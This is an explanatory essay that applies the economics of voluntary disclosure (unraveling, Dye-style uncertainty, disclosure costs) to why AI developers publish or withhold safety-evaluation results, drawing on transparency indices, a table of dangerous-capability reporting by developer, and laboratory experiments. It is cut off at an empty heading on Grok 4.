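# Why AI developers can stay silent about safety results: hidden testing, disclosure costs and naive buyers

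## Why would a developer be expected to publish even its bad safety results?

Companies that build large AI models test them for safety. In these tests, called evaluations, a tester gives the model a set of tasks or questions and scores the answers by a fixed rule. The result might be how often the model complied with a harmful request, or how many steps of a simulated break-in it completed. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether the model can help someone cause serious harm, such as with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A developer may publish a system card (or model card) alongside the model, a document that reports its tests, the model's limits and the safeguards around it. The developer chooses which results to include, within whatever the law requires.

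Economists have studied this choice since the late 1970s, using ordinary goods rather than AI models. The seller knows how good the product is, the buyer does not, and the seller can either prove the quality or say nothing. The classic result is that, under certain conditions, every seller except the very worst proves its quality, even if no law requires it, because buyers take silence as bad news. Economists call the chain of inferences behind this result "unraveling". VoxEU, a website where economists write for a general audience, illustrates it with restaurant hygiene grades. A restaurant with an A will post it. Once the A restaurants have done so, a B restaurant that posts nothing looks like a C or worse, so it posts its grade too. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade until only the lowest stays hidden.

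Here the seller is an AI developer. The buyer is whoever decides what the model is worth after seeing a safety result or seeing nothing, such as an investor or a company choosing a supplier. Theory papers call the two parties sender and receiver. A safety score is the result of an evaluation, and a higher score means a safer model. Silence means there is no published result, whatever the cause.

### Five developers

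Suppose five developers have each run the same evaluation and scored 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Buyers know the five scores but not which developer has which, and they pay a price equal to the score they expect a model to have. A developer that publishes a score of 70 earns 70. A developer that stays silent earns the average score buyers expect among silent developers.

If all five keep quiet, that average is 50. The developers with 70 and 90 would then sell below their worth, so they publish. The remaining three have 10, 30 and 50, which average 30, so the developer with 50 now gains 20 by publishing. That leaves 10 and 30, which average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too. Buyers pay the last developer 10 whether or not it publishes, because they can work out its result by elimination.

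The rounds are only steps in the reasoning, and each developer and buyer can work through all of them in advance. The end point is quicker to see in any group of two or more silent developers with different scores. The best of them scores above the group's average, so it would do better by publishing, and they cannot all stay silent.

Vague statements don't help a seller any more than silence does. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can't lie but can be as vague as he likes. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". By the same logic, if a developer announced only that its model had scored "above 30", buyers would pay as if the score were barely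 above 30.

### The general result

Hart and Grossman reached an early form of this result for company takeovers in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (1980), and Grossman generalised it to product quality the next year. He was most interested in a monopolist, since it is fairly obvious that good sellers will set themselves apart when many compete. Buyers can't compare a monopolist with rivals, but they can infer that it would have claimed higher quality if it could. Grossman also assumed that the seller would never deal with the same buyers again, which gives it the strongest reason to hide poor quality, and he still found that it would disclose fully. His buyers need no past experience of the seller, because they can work out what kind of seller would profit from saying so little.

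Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each of them but may not misreport any. His equilibrium, the state in which nobody wants to change course, has three conditions. For every report the salesman could make, the buyer buys the amount that suits him best given what he concludes from it. The salesman picks whichever true report sells most. The buyer's conclusions fit what the salesman actually does. If the first condition did not cover every possible report, there would also be an equilibrium in which the buyer has resolved to ignore everything and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. Milgrom thought it unreasonable that a buyer would ignore precise information put in front of him. With that case ruled out, the salesman conceals nothing that bears on the purchase, and the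 buyer treats anything missing with "extreme skepticism".

The mathematics is short. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of teaching slides from Stanford University, writes it for a firm and its investors, and the same notation works for a developer. Let x be the developer's safety score and P the price that buyers pay a silent developer. In equilibrium two things hold:

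- P = E[x | silence], so that the price of silence equals the average score of the developers that stay silent;
- a developer publishes if x is at least P, and otherwise stays silent.

Putting the second line into the first gives P = E[x | x < P], so the price a silent developer gets must equal the average of all scores below that price. But an average of numbers below P is itself below P, so the equation has no solution as long as any scores lie below P. P must therefore fall to the lowest possible score, where no developer gains by staying silent.

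For worked examples it helps to replace the five developers with a continuous range, in which scores spread evenly (uniformly, in the statistical term) between 0 and 100. Call t the disclosure threshold, the score above which developers publish and below which they stay silent. The silent developers then have scores between 0 and t, with an average of t/2. The developer exactly at the threshold gets t by publishing and t/2 by keeping quiet, and for it to be indifferent the two must be equal:

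t = t/2, which holds only at t = 0.

With each inference, the value of silence halves, from 50 to 25 to 12.5, and after seven steps it is less than 1. The starting point makes little difference. Smith begins with students whose grades lie between 2.0 and 4.0, of whom only those above 3.8 disclose. Silence is then worth 2.9, falls to 2.45 in the next round, and keeps falling. On the 0 to 100 scale, t is also the percentage of developers with a result that stay silent, so if t were 40, 40 per cent of them would not disclose.

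### What the argument assumes

Sellers in ordinary markets do not behave like this. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) lists restaurants that did not post hygiene grades until they had to, universities that publicised only the rankings in which they did well, and many grocery products that carried no nutritional information before it became compulsory. Since the logic is sound, at least one of the assumptions must be false. Six assumptions matter for AI developers, and each supports a particular step in the five-developer example.

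**Buyers know that the developer has the result.** Suppose there are five more developers that never ran the evaluation, cannot prove that they did not, and have models with an average safety of 50. The developers with 70 and 90 publish as before. Buyers then rate a silent developer's model at 42.5, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That leaves the developers with 10 and 30 and the five untested ones in the silent group, with an average of about 41. The developer with 30 would lose by publishing, so the chain of disclosures stops there.

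This argument assumes that publishing is free. Suppose instead that it costs a developer 15. If silence is worth 30, a developer whose results are worth 50 still publishes, because it keeps 35. If silence is worth 20, a developer whose results are worth 30 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with only 15.

**Buyers can verify what developers publish.** If any developer could publish a score of 90 without risk, buyers would learn nothing from a published 90 and would keep paying every developer 50. The first step would then fail, because the developers with 70 and 90 could not stand out.

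**Buyers draw the inference.** If buyers see the developers with 70 and 90 publish but still value a silent developer at 50, the average of all five, the chain stops after its first step. The developer with 50 has no reason to publish, and the ones with 10 and 30 would lose 40 and 20 by doing so.

**Buyers care about the result.** A buyer may understand what a developer's silence implies and still choose a model on price or speed. If every buyer pays the same for a model that scores 90 as for one that scores 10, no developer gains by publishing its score, and the chain of disclosures never starts.

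**Buyers agree on which results are better.** Suppose instead that half the buyers pay an amount equal to the safety score, while the other half, who see a very cautious model as crippled, pay 100 minus the score. A developer then receives 50 on average whether it publishes or stays silent, regardless of its score. Real buyers could disagree in this way. For example, skill at finding weaknesses in software makes a model more dangerous, but a firm that sells security testing may want the model for that skill.

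Sellers may also be unable to tell how buyers will take their news. *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing* (Suijs, 2001) models two firms that compete for one investor's money. Each firm knows its own return but not whether that return is high or low for its industry, so publishing may send the money to the other firm. Full disclosure is still possible if the investor can commit to being sceptical of silence. But if both firms think they are unlikely to be the better one, there is also an equilibrium in which both stay silent, and there can even be one in which firms disclose low returns and withhold high ones. They do so because an investor who hears nothing from a weak industry may put the money elsewhere altogether. The usual pattern, in which sellers disclose good news and withhold bad news, therefore depends on sellers knowing whether their news is good.

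Three of these failures have become the standard exceptions to unraveling. The first is Dye-style uncertainty, named after a model Ronald Dye published in 1985, in which buyers cannot tell whether the evaluation was run. The second is a disclosure cost, which Robert Verrecchia analysed in 1983 and which makes publishing expensive. The third is naive buyers, who do not read silence as bad news. In the example, each of the three stops the chain partway, so the developers with the best scores publish and those with the worst do not. The other three failures, in the pure form given here, stop the chain before it begins, so nobody has a reason to publish. The standard exceptions are therefore the natural candidates for explaining why some developers publish only some of their safety results. They are not the only possible explanation, since a market can mix buyers who care about safety with indifferent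 buyers, and some results are much easier to check than others.

### How much of a safety result outsiders can check

The theory relies heavily on verification, which AI evaluations allow only in part. Grossman has in mind claims like the weight of a diamond, which a third party can check cheaply after the sale. He contrasts them with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check, partly because it is unclear what "best" means. A safety score falls between the two. If the evaluation is public and the model is on sale, an outsider can rerun the test and compare results. But the score depends on the version of the model, whether its safeguards were switched on, what tools it could use, how many attempts it got, and how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability being tested. A developer may have tested an earlier version that no outsider can obtain. It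 may also have used private questions, which is reasonable for biological weapons because the questions themselves could help an attacker.

Smith points out that an auditor or the prospect of a lawsuit may be enough to keep a disclosure truthful, even if the buyer doesn't check it. An outside evaluator with access to the model could act as the auditor, though it can vouch only for what the developer has let it see.

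In Grossman's model, a seller who cannot prove quality directly can offer a warranty instead. A buyer may find it hard to verify how well a car was built but easy to see whether it breaks down, so the seller can give a warranty against breakdown. Buyers infer from anything less than a full warranty that the seller has something to hide, and the result is much the same as with full disclosure. An AI developer could in principle promise compensation for failures that the customer can observe. Such a promise looks much weaker for the harms that dangerous-capability evaluations concern, because it would be difficult to show that an attacker had relied on a particular model, and the damage could exceed what any company is able to pay.

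Even if every published number is correct, the developer may know more than it published. Milgrom acknowledges that his proof makes a strong assumption here, in effect that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports his most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each fact left out is no better than the weakest one reported. The buyer can only do this if he knows how many facts there are. A reader of a system card generally does not know this, because developers run many evaluations on a model and there is no fixed list of them. A reader who has never heard of a particular kind of evaluation also cannot hold its absence against the developer. Grossman noticed a version of this problem in the housing market, where a house can have so many possible defects that a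 buyer does not know what to ask about. He thought that disclosure laws appear to have benefits in such cases, although he otherwise saw no need for them where disclosure is free.

Jiang (2019) shows in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* that when buyers can verify information, a seller can no longer lie but can still leave things out. His example is a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to outside investors. The manager can show them genuine returns but start the record after the bad early weeks. Investors do not know when trading began, so they cannot tell whether the record is complete. Similarly, someone who reads a system card that honestly reports twelve evaluations cannot tell from the card whether the developer ran twelve or twenty.

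## How much do AI developers actually publish about safety?

If unraveling worked as the theory describes, nearly every developer with a safety result would publish it. Two regular surveys track what developers publish in practice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a survey by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies' disclosures on topics ranging from training data to user numbers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers only safety and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

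### The transparency index

Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on, using an index of 100 indicators. A company earned one point for each indicator on which it had disclosed enough. Two researchers scored each answer separately, and the companies could contest their scores before publication. The average was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

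The fall in the average score from 58 to about 41 exaggerates the decline in disclosure, because the two averages are based on different indicators. Of the 100 indicators behind the later average, 55 were new, 36 were altered, and 9 stayed the same. Several became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as loose as "text generation", but now it had to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

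The set of companies also changed. xAI, Midjourney and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were scored for the first time and averaged 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, seven scores fell and two rose. Judging from the published figures, these nine companies' scores fell by only 5 or 6 points on average.

Data collection also changed. In 2024 every company in the index wrote its own report and could include information it had never published. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources. Those six scored about half as much on average. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a web summary of the same study, 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier.

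But some of the decline was real. Meta listed the categories of risky request it considered for Llama 2, such as criminal activity and unqualified medical advice, but published neither a similar list nor a technical report for Llama 4.

The overall average is a poor guide to safety disclosure in any case, since only ten of the indicators directly concern a model's risks and the safeguards built into it. The results on individual indicators are more useful:

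- 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their model could do;
- 9 listed the risks they had considered;
- 4 published evaluations of those risks when they released the model (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI);
- 3 published evidence of how well their safeguards worked (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI).

At least five companies therefore named risks without publishing how their model had performed on them. A company can also earn a point for risk evaluation without evaluating a dangerous capability. The results that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM cover explicit content, discrimination, violence and leaks of personal data, among other things, but not biological weapons or cyberattacks.

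The largest American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, ranked in the middle for openness. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. That explanation would fit the scores, but scores alone can't establish a motive.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

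The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven outside experts to grade them from A to F. One of the six grades is for information sharing, which covers much more than test results, so a company could publish every evaluation it had run and still lose marks. The grade also depends on whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its model, how it lobbies on safety laws, and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe.

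The evidence the institute gave its experts is more informative. It lists which dangerous-capability evaluations each company had reported for its main model in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research (whether the model could speed up or automate AI development), misalignment (deception and other behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions), and manipulation (influence over people's beliefs and behaviour). The table shows this record alongside the information-sharing grades.

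| Developer and model | Information-sharing grade | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | B+ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | B- | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | B- | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | yes | yes | yes | yes | none |
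| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D | yes | yes | none | yes | yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | D | no details | skill score only | none | none | none |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | D | none | none | none | none | none |
| DeepSeek, V4 | D- | none | none | none | none | none |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | D- | none | none | none | none | none |

A "yes" means only that the company reported something. Anthropic's entry on biology and chemistry includes sessions in which specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model, and a test of whether it could design DNA sequences that evade the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. xAI's entry on cyberattacks consists of two benchmarks and a comparison with other models.

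Whether a test result counts as safety disclosure depends partly on how the developer presents it. Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, published a score of 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find weaknesses in real software. Z.ai presented the score as a measure of ability, and the Future of Life Institute did not count it as risk assessment. Anthropic reported results on the same benchmark as part of its assessment of cyber risk.

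When the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in the summer of 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published detailed results from dangerous-capability evaluations. Meta had named some tests without giving figures, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had published no results. By June 2026 Meta and xAI had begun to report results, bringing the total to five of the seven. Alibaba and Mistral, which appear only in the 2026 table, reported none.

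Disclosure grew on this narrower measure even though the transparency index fell. Both can be true because most of what the index scores is unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The growth may not be wholly voluntary, though, and unraveling is a theory about voluntary disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

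### Three kinds of silence

The gaps in the table are of different kinds, and they ask different things of a buyer who wants to draw the sceptical inference.

In the **no report** case, the developer releases a model without publishing safety results of the relevant kind. When xAI released Grok 3 in 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no relevant model card, and the announcement did not mention safety evaluations. DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on its R1 model contained nothing on safety evaluations. This is the kind of silence in the five-developer example. Anyone who looks for a result can see that none was published, but not why.

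A developer can publish a report but leave out a test that a reader might expect. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1, dated November 2025, gives results on biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), but nothing on AI research. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described xAI's risk assessment as having "gaping holes". A buyer who read only this card, and not those from companies that did report on AI research, might not notice the omission.

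Readers can also infer more from some omissions than from others. In a human uplift trial, researchers give some volunteers access to a model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups do at a task related to causing harm. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine models. Anthropic had run trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.7, it listed the kinds of evaluation it had used for biological and chemical risks, and uplift trials were not among them, so a reader can reasonably conclude that there was no trial. OpenAI did not mention uplift trials in its GPT-5.5 card, so a reader cannot tell whether it decided against a trial, ran one and withheld the result, or never considered it.

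A developer may publish a **bare result**, saying that it ran a test or giving the outcome without the detail needed to judge it. In 2025 Meta wrote that it had evaluated whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks and find security weaknesses, and that experts had designed tests for chemical and biological risks. It gave no figures for any of these tests. Grossman's example of boxes of apples suggests that a fully sceptical buyer would assume the results were the worst that the wording allowed. But a less careful reader may find "we tested for this" more reassuring than no statement at all.

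Published results often lack the details needed to check them. Of the 12 companies that published capability evaluations, Wan and colleagues found that only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. Only IBM did so for risk evaluations. None of the 13 companies disclosed how far their training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot rule out that a high score partly reflects memorized answers. Sometimes the details are in a report on another model. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, for more on how the company runs the evaluations.

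Outside review could make up for some of this. Five of the 13 companies in the transparency index named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. But in 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations, and that developers sometimes paid the outsiders who tested their models.

### Results before and after safeguards

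Even a detailed report can give only half of what a reader needs, because a dangerous-capability evaluation can have two results. One comes from testing the model with its safeguards removed or weakened, and indicates what it can do. The other comes from testing the model as customers receive it, trained to refuse harmful requests and often fitted with filters that block dangerous questions or answers.

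Meta reported Muse Spark's risk both with and without safeguards. Without them, the model met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. With them, Meta judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower", which was low enough to release the model under its policy. Someone told only the second result would know that Meta thought the model fit to release, but not how much that judgement depended on the safeguards.

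Suppose a model has a safety score of 20 without safeguards and 80 with them. A developer that publishes only the 80 is telling the truth, and 80 may be the relevant number for a company that uses the model through the developer's own service. But the 20 matters more to anyone worried that attackers will bypass the safeguards, or steal the model and remove them. Publishing only the 20 would make the product look less safe than it is, because the developer sells it with the safeguards in place.

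The difference between the two scores also measures how well the safeguards work, and this is the topic on which disclosure drops most sharply. Eight companies in the transparency index described the safeguards they had trained into their model, and five of them explained the risk each safeguard was meant to address. Only three published evaluations of whether the safeguards worked, and none released enough for an outsider to repeat the measurement.

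To get the result without safeguards, developers often test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic, Meta and xAI all reported using such versions to test the models in the table above, and OpenAI gave outside testers versions that refused less often. These results may still include the effect of a safeguard. While training Claude Opus 4.7, for example, Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and turning off refusals would not necessarily restore any ability lost this way.

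### What the indices cannot show

Both indices score what companies publish. The transparency index gives a company a point for risk evaluations only if it evaluated the model's risks before release and disclosed the results at release. A company gets no point if it never ran the tests, kept the results private, or published them late. Google is not among the four companies that earned the point for the models scored in 2025, even though the Future of Life Institute credited it with detailed results for a Gemini 2.5 model that summer. The requirement to publish at release may explain the difference.

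The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. It had no way to check official reports, so it had to assume they were truthful. To fill some of the gaps, it sent the companies a questionnaire, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the index began. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which had published no dangerous-capability evaluations, did not reply either, so the questionnaire did not fill the largest gaps in the public record.

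For the same reason, these figures cannot simply be put into the model of unraveling. On the 0 to 100 scale, the disclosure threshold t equals the percentage of developers *with a result* that stay silent. Four of the 13 companies in the transparency index earned a point for publishing risk evaluations, but the index does not show how many of the other nine ran evaluations without publishing them. If all nine did, nine of the 13 companies with a result would be silent and t would be about 69. If only two did, two of six would be silent and t would be about 33. If none did, t would be 0.

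## What happens when buyers cannot tell whether an evaluation was run?

In the earlier example, five untested developers were enough to stop the chain of disclosures because buyers could not tell them from developers hiding a result. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, whose release would move the share price but not change future earnings. Releasing it would not harm the business, so the cost of disclosure could not explain their silence. One of his two answers was that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding information from one who never had any.

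In the AI version of the theory, there is a probability q that a developer has run the evaluation and holds a result. Buyers know q but not whether this particular developer has a result. A developer with a result can publish it truthfully and at no cost, but a developer without one cannot prove that it has none.

### A hundred developers

Suppose 75 of 100 developers ran the evaluation and got scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. The remaining 25 did not run it, and their models have an average safety of 50. In equilibrium, developers publish any score above 33.3, so 50 of the 75 publish and the other 25 that ran it stay silent.

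The silent group then has 50 members. Half were tested and scored an average of 16.7, and the other half are untested and average 50. The group's average is 33.3, which is what buyers pay when a developer is silent. A developer that scored 40 would be paid less if it stayed silent, and one that scored 30 would be paid less if it disclosed its score, so no developer gains by switching.

Buyers here know that half the silent developers are hiding a poor result, so they pay 33.3 instead of 50. Because they can't tell which half, they underpay untested developers by 16.7 on average and overpay developers with hidden results by the same amount.

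### The threshold equation

Jung and Kwon put the threshold into a general formula in 1988. Let F(t) be the cumulative distribution of scores, meaning the share of results that are no higher than t, and let f be the matching density. The silent group consists of the untested developers, a share 1 − q of the total, and the developers with results below the threshold, a share qF(t). Its average, and therefore the price of silence, is

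P = [(1 − q) × mean + q × ∫₀ᵗ x f(x) dx] / [(1 − q) + qF(t)].

A developer exactly at the threshold earns t by publishing and P by staying silent, so P must equal t. Integration by parts turns ∫₀ᵗ x f(x) dx into tF(t) − ∫₀ᵗ F(x) dx. After multiplying out, the terms in tF(t) cancel, which leaves

(1 − q)(mean − t) = q ∫₀ᵗ F(x) dx.

The left side is what untested developers lose because buyers suspect them of withholding poor results, and the right side is what developers with poor results gain because buyers think they may not have tested. *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) describes the same balance as one between an expected downgrade and a kind of expected upgrade.

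As t rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows from zero, so the two are equal at exactly one threshold. This threshold is always below the mean, because the left side is zero at the mean. Developers with above-average results therefore never stay silent, however rare testing is.

For scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, F(x) is x/100 and the integral is t²/200. The equation becomes (1 − q)(50 − t) = qt²/200, and its solution is

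t = 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

The share of developers that stay silent, whether or not they tested, is √(1 − q). The chance that a silent developer tested is 1 − √(1 − q).

| Chance that a developer tested (q) | Disclosure threshold (t) | Silent developers per 100 | Of these, holding a result | Chance that a silent developer did test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 71 | 21 | 29% |
| 75% | 33.3 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
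| 90% | 24.0 | 32 | 22 | 68% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 10 | 9 | 90% |

Unraveling returns only slowly as q approaches 100 per cent. When 99 developers in 100 run the evaluation, nine of them still hide the result. The number of hidden results is highest when q is 75 per cent. Below that level, there are fewer results to hide. Above it, so few developers are untested that buyers are more likely to read silence as a sign of a bad result. If the share of developers who test rose from half to three-quarters, the industry would publish more results but also hide slightly more.

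The formula can also be used to calculate q, the chance that a company has a result, from the share of companies that stay silent. In the 2025 transparency index, nine of the 13 companies, or 69 per cent, earned no point for publishing risk evaluations at release. If Dye-style uncertainty were the only reason for their silence, q would be about 52 per cent, and roughly three of the nine would have had a result. This is more an illustration than an estimate, because it assumes that scores are evenly spread and that q is the same for companies as different as IBM and Midjourney.

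Dye assumed that investors know q, the probability that a company has information it could disclose, but Gietzmann and Ostaszewski point out that he did not explain how they learn it. In a stock market, an observer could infer investors' estimate of q from how far the share price falls when a company says nothing. A fall from 50 to 33.3 would imply a q of 75 per cent. There is no comparable price for a missing safety evaluation, so buyers of AI have to estimate q from what they know about how developers test.

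### Why untested developers shelter tested ones

Suppose every developer with a result published it. Silence would then mean that a developer had not tested, and buyers would pay that developer 50. A developer with a score of 20 would therefore gain 30 by staying silent, so full disclosure cannot last if any developers have not tested.

Buyers can respond to silence by paying less, but only down to a point. With q at 75 per cent, silence would be worth 35 whether developers hid only scores below 20 or all scores below 50. At the equilibrium threshold it is worth 33.3, the lowest value any threshold can produce. Each hidden score pulls the silent group's average towards it, so the average is lowest when the best hidden score equals the average. Buyers in equilibrium are therefore already as suspicious of silence as any threshold would justify, and some developers still profit from staying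 silent.

All of this depends on untested developers being unable to prove that they have no result. Buyers pay them 33.3 for models worth 50 on average, so these developers would prove it if they could. The only silent developers left would then be those hiding results, and the chain of disclosures would run to the end, as it did with the original five. But untested developers have no evidence comparable to a published score to prove that they ran no test. A public statement would not prove it, because a developer with a score of 5 could make the same statement. An auditor might confirm it from the developer's records, but only if those records were complete.

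Dye also assumed that having a result is unrelated to how good the result is. This is doubtful for AI, and the error could go either way. A careless developer may skip both the tests and the safeguards. If untested models averaged 20 instead of 50, the threshold at a q of 75 per cent would fall from 33.3 to 16.1, since there would be less to gain from passing as untested. On the other hand, a developer with a small, weak model may skip dangerous-capability evaluations because it expects to find little danger. If untested models averaged 80, the threshold would rise to 46.9. (Whether a developer tests may also depend on whether it would have to publish, which is a separate problem.)

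Developers with bad scores can hide among untested developers, and also among those that stay silent for other reasons. Smith notes that the same reasoning applies when some managers do not care about the share price or cannot credibly convey what they know. A developer that expects its customers to ignore safety has no reason to publish any score, and buyers cannot tell its silence from that of a developer with a bad one.

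The theory also implies that a reputation for safety does not affect how often a developer publishes. Smith proves this for scores that follow a bell curve, and it also holds for evenly spread scores. If buyers know that one developer's models are generally safer, they pay more for those models even when the developer publishes nothing. Its threshold for publishing therefore rises by the same amount, and it hides the same share of its results. Under this theory, buyers' greater confidence that Anthropic runs the tests could explain why it publishes more evaluations than Mistral, but their belief that its models are safer could not.

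### When some buyers know that a result exists

An employee or an outside tester may reveal that a developer has run an evaluation. *Is there more voluntary disclosure if investors are better informed?* (Ebert and Schneider, 2017) studies what happens when investors sometimes learn that a firm has information. According to the paper, Dye (1998) showed that firms disclose more when more investors can see whether a firm has information. Ebert and Schneider reach the same conclusion for a wide range of distributions, but find that it reverses if investors learn the information itself.

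Suppose q stays at 75 per cent and buyers have an even chance of learning that a hidden result exists, but not what it is. When they learn of one, they infer that it must be poor and pay the average of all hidden results. The threshold for publishing then falls from 33.3 to 26.4, so developers publish more. A developer hiding a result gets 13.2 if buyers find out and 39.6 if they don't. The second figure is higher than before because buyers have already identified some of the developers who are hiding results. This makes silence more tempting, but the risk of getting only 13.2 outweighs it.

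If buyers instead learn the score itself, they pay the developer what it would have earned by publishing. A developer therefore loses nothing if it is caught, and still earns more than before if its silence goes undetected. The threshold rises to 38.7, so developers publish less. Buyers are still better informed, because they discover half of the hidden scores. About 15 results per 100 developers remain unknown to them, compared with 25 when nothing leaks.

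Outside researchers who rerun an evaluation on a released model reveal the score, while a leak about internal testing usually reveals only that a score exists. By this reasoning, the leak does more than the rerun to make developers publish their results.

Ebert and Schneider also describe an extension by Jung and Kwon, in which investors may hear bad news about a firm from someone else. If a manager fears this, they will release any information slightly better than the outside report. Similarly, if researchers publicly broke a model's safeguards, its developer might publish test results that it had thought too mediocre to release.

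### When results arrive over time

Evaluations take time, and a developer may launch a model before they are finished. Suppose that half of all developers have a result at launch, and that half of those still without one get one each month after that. Then q rises from 50 per cent at launch to 75 per cent after one month and 87.5 per cent after two, and the threshold falls from 41.4 to 33.3 to 26.1. A developer with a score of 38 at launch stays silent at first but publishes the same score a month later, because buyers have become less willing to believe that it has no result.

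A developer usually runs more than one evaluation, which makes late publication harder to interpret. *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011, preliminary draft) models a manager who may receive two pieces of information, each either early or late, and who can publish both, one or neither. Applied to AI, the model implies that if a developer publishes one result at launch and nothing afterwards, buyers' opinion of the missing result stays the same or falls over time, because the developer is increasingly likely to have it.

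If two developers have each published only the same single result, buyers value the one that published it late at least as highly as the one that published it at launch, even though early publication looks more open. The reason is what buyers infer about the missing result, which neither developer has published. Suppose buyers' average guess about its score is 40. Any developer that had this result and scored above 40 would have published it by now, so those still hiding it scored below 40. Buyers can rule out more of these low scorers when the published result came late. For example, a developer that already had the missing result at launch, with a score of 35, might well have published it then, before the other result arrived. Ruling out these below-average developers raises the average for those that remain, a larger share of whom never had a second result.

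A buyer who judges every late system card more harshly could therefore be making a mistake. But the argument assumes that results arrive at random, and it concerns what buyers believe after the late result is published, so it is little help to someone who has to choose a model on launch day.

### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, researchers can set q themselves and see what each seller knows. King and Wallin (1991) tested the theory this way in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*. *Does manager voluntarily disclose private information?* (Ueeda, 2001), which reviews the early disclosure experiments, reports that their markets ran for 50 trading periods. The asset for sale was worth one of eight equally likely amounts, from 15 to 85 in steps of 10. The chance that the seller had no information about the asset was zero, 10 per cent or 30 per cent.

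Dye's theory predicts that a seller who knows the value will hide at most the lowest of these eight amounts if buyers are certain that the seller knows it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the seller doesn't know the value, an informed seller should hide 15 and 25. At 30 per cent, an informed seller should also hide 35. King and Wallin found that sellers hid a wider range of values as this chance rose, although the exact predictions failed. Ueeda adds that sellers also stayed silent in 8 of 34 cases where the theory predicted full disclosure, so it did not explain all of the silence even in a market designed to isolate its effect.

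Jansen and Pollak (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, ran an experiment in which participants played two competing firms that sometimes learned whether demand was high or low. A firm could prove what it had learned, but could not prove that it had learned nothing. When the firms competed by choosing how much to produce, participants disclosed low demand more often than high demand, since news of high demand would encourage the rival to produce more. When they competed on price, participants disclosed high demand more often, because a rival who expects high demand charges more. In both cases, participants used the rival's uncertainty about what they knew to withhold news that would prompt a harmful response.

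Dickhaut, Ledyard and colleagues (2003), in *Information management and valuation*, also used experiments to study selective disclosure and were interested in how sophisticated and naive bidders respond to it.

### The case of Grok 4

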